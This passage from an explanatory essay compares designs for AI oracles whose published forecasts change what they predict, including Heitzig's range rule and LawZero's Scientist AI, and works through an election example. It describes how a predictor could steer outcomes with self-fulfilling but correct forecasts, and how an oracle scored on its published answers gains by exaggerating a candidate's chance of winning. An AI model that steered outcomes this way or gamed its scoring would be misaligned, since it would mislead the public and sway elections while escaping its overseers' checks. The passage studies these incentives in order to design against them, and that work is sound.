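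Under this rule, the founder would also never learn that a forecast of 90% could come true. Heitzig offers a wider version, in which the range must include every self-consistent forecast. For the start-up, that range is 10% to 90%. It treats the possible futures equally but gives an investor very little information, and announcing it would leave the real chance at about 41%. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the designers still have to choose, but they do so once, in public, and before they know the question.

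The rule also assumes that all readers act on the same part of the answer. During an election, one party might quote the top of a range while its opponents quote the bottom.

The oracle also has to predict how people would react to answers it has never published, which is hard in practice. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the outcome of each possible answer, then using a separate search to find the range. Developers can grade the network on accuracy without rewarding it for the range that the search picks. But they only see what happens after the answer they publish, and Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem.

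### The Scientist AI

The research organisation LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, a design that also separates prediction from the choice of what to publish. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the aim as separating understanding of the world from preferences about how it should turn out. In an interview with Yoshua Bengio, one of the designers, Wiblin compared the system to a weather model, which has no preferences about the weather. Weather forecasts don't change the weather, however, so the comparison leaves out the difficult case of forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict.

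The first part of the design is a predictor, which Bengio and colleagues would train on a fixed collection of records to estimate how likely any statement is, given those records. The records distinguish facts, such as measurements, from claims that somebody made. Developers may not reward or select a version of the predictor because of what its published answers caused. They may not even choose between saved versions by checking which was more accurate in use. A later training run may include the observed outcomes, but only as ordinary records.

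The predictor treats a published answer as an intervention. If an oracle has usually published high figures for candidates with strong campaigns, a published figure of 55% is evidence of a strong campaign. The predictor must ignore that evidence and estimate what would happen if someone set the published figure to 55% and changed nothing else about the race. Repeating this for every possible figure gives an estimate of the reaction function.

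The second part, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold, is program code that decides what to publish. It looks for a figure that the predictor would still give if that figure were published. If no such figure exists, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. If there are several, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of a harm the designers have specified. It also withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of that harm too much compared with publishing nothing. In the bank example, a scaffold designed to avoid runs would publish 10%. Heitzig proposes the range as an alternative criterion, but the scaffold publishes only one answer.

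Bengio and colleagues use an example to show how a predictor could steer outcomes without being wrong. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the chance the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so the predictor could choose forecasts that push the counter towards any number.

To rule this out, they require a predictor's forecasts to stay the same when someone swaps the labels on futures that were equally likely at the outset. In the example, one such swap exchanges left and right. A predictor that meets the requirement can't push the counter towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −10. It could still hold the counter at zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. The ideal predictor provably meets the requirement, but a trained one only approximates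 the ideal. How the formal requirement relates to the ban on feedback is still partly open.

The main safety theorem caps the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the cap would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but nobody can calculate them directly. Their accuracy guarantees also apply only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and they have not worked out whether the system stays safe when several such predictors interact.

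The argument that R is small assumes that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. To harm users of a mental-health chatbot, for example, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 people. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000. But one published figure may be enough to start a bank run. The theorem doesn't cover harms that a single mistaken forecast could easily cause, so protection against them depends mainly on the scaffold's criteria.

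A predictor can make its forecasts come true even if developers never reward it for influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same choice five times, with an AI prediction each time. The rule behind the predictions never changed, but their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to them. Someone who saw only the scores might think the AI had improved. If a later version of the Scientist AI learned from such data, it would need records of which predictions people had seen.

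### What each design would publish before an election

In the worked example with a bandwagon effect of k = 0.2, candidate A would win 52% of the vote without a forecast and 52.5% after the self-consistent one. With a standard error of 2 points, this half-point gain, too small for a poll to detect, raises A's chance of winning from 84% to Φ(1.25), or 89%.

| Design | Published share for A | Published chance that A wins |
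|---|---|---|
| Oracle graded on its published answers by squared error | 52.5% | Close to 100% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 52% | 84% |
| Hudson's competing oracles | One figure for each listed response | One figure for each listed response |
| Heitzig's range | 52% to 52.5% | 84% to 89% |
| Scientist AI | 52.5% | 89% |

The first oracle has no reason to exaggerate A's share of the vote, because the uncertainty in the vote stays at 2 points whatever it publishes, but it does have a reason to exaggerate A's chance of winning. If it publishes 99.9% and readers infer the matching share, 56.2%, A's real chance rises to about 95%. The average squared error is then 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 89%.

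The counterfactual oracle's forecast of A's vote share is only 0.4 points too low, but it gives A an 84% chance of winning when the real chance, once people have read the forecast, is 88%. These figures assume that readers correctly convert a chance of winning into a vote share. If they expected A to win 64.6% of the vote, as people shown an 87% chance did in Westwood and colleagues' survey, A would gain almost 3 points instead of half a point. To be self-consistent, an oracle therefore has to predict how people will misread its forecast as well as how they will react to it.

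The figures also depend on the direction of the reaction. With an underdog effect of the same size, the self-consistent forecast is 51.7%, which gives A an 80% chance. Heitzig's simple rule doesn't apply, because a higher forecast now lowers the result. A related formula for straight-line reactions gives a forecast of 51.6% to 52%, or a 79% to 84% chance. A developer must know whether voters favour leaders or underdogs to choose between publishing 80% and 89%, but not to publish the counterfactual oracle's 84%.

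The designs differ more when several forecasts are self-consistent. In the earlier example with strong reactions near 50%, A would get 51% of the vote without a forecast, and forecasts of 45%, 49% and 57% would each come true. The counterfactual oracle would publish 51%, and A would get 53%. Heitzig's range would be 51% to 57%. The Scientist AI's scaffold would have to choose among the three self-consistent forecasts, and its choice would decide who wins. It could not pick the least harmful forecast unless its designers had decided whose victory would do more harm. It would be more neutral to pick a forecast that keeps the winner voters would have chosen without one.

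Sometimes no published forecast can do that. In the earlier example where everyone expected A to get 55%, A would win with 50.5% if no forecast were published, but would lose if the Scientist AI published the self-consistent forecast of 48.6%. If the counterfactual oracle published 50.5%, A's share would fall to about 49.2%, and A would still lose. Heitzig's range would be 48.6% to 50.5%, and A would lose whichever figure in it voters acted on. With a standard error of 2 points, publishing the self-consistent forecast cuts A's chance of winning from 60% to 24%. The scaffold could prevent this by withholding the forecast, but only if its designers had listed a changed winner as a harm to avoid.
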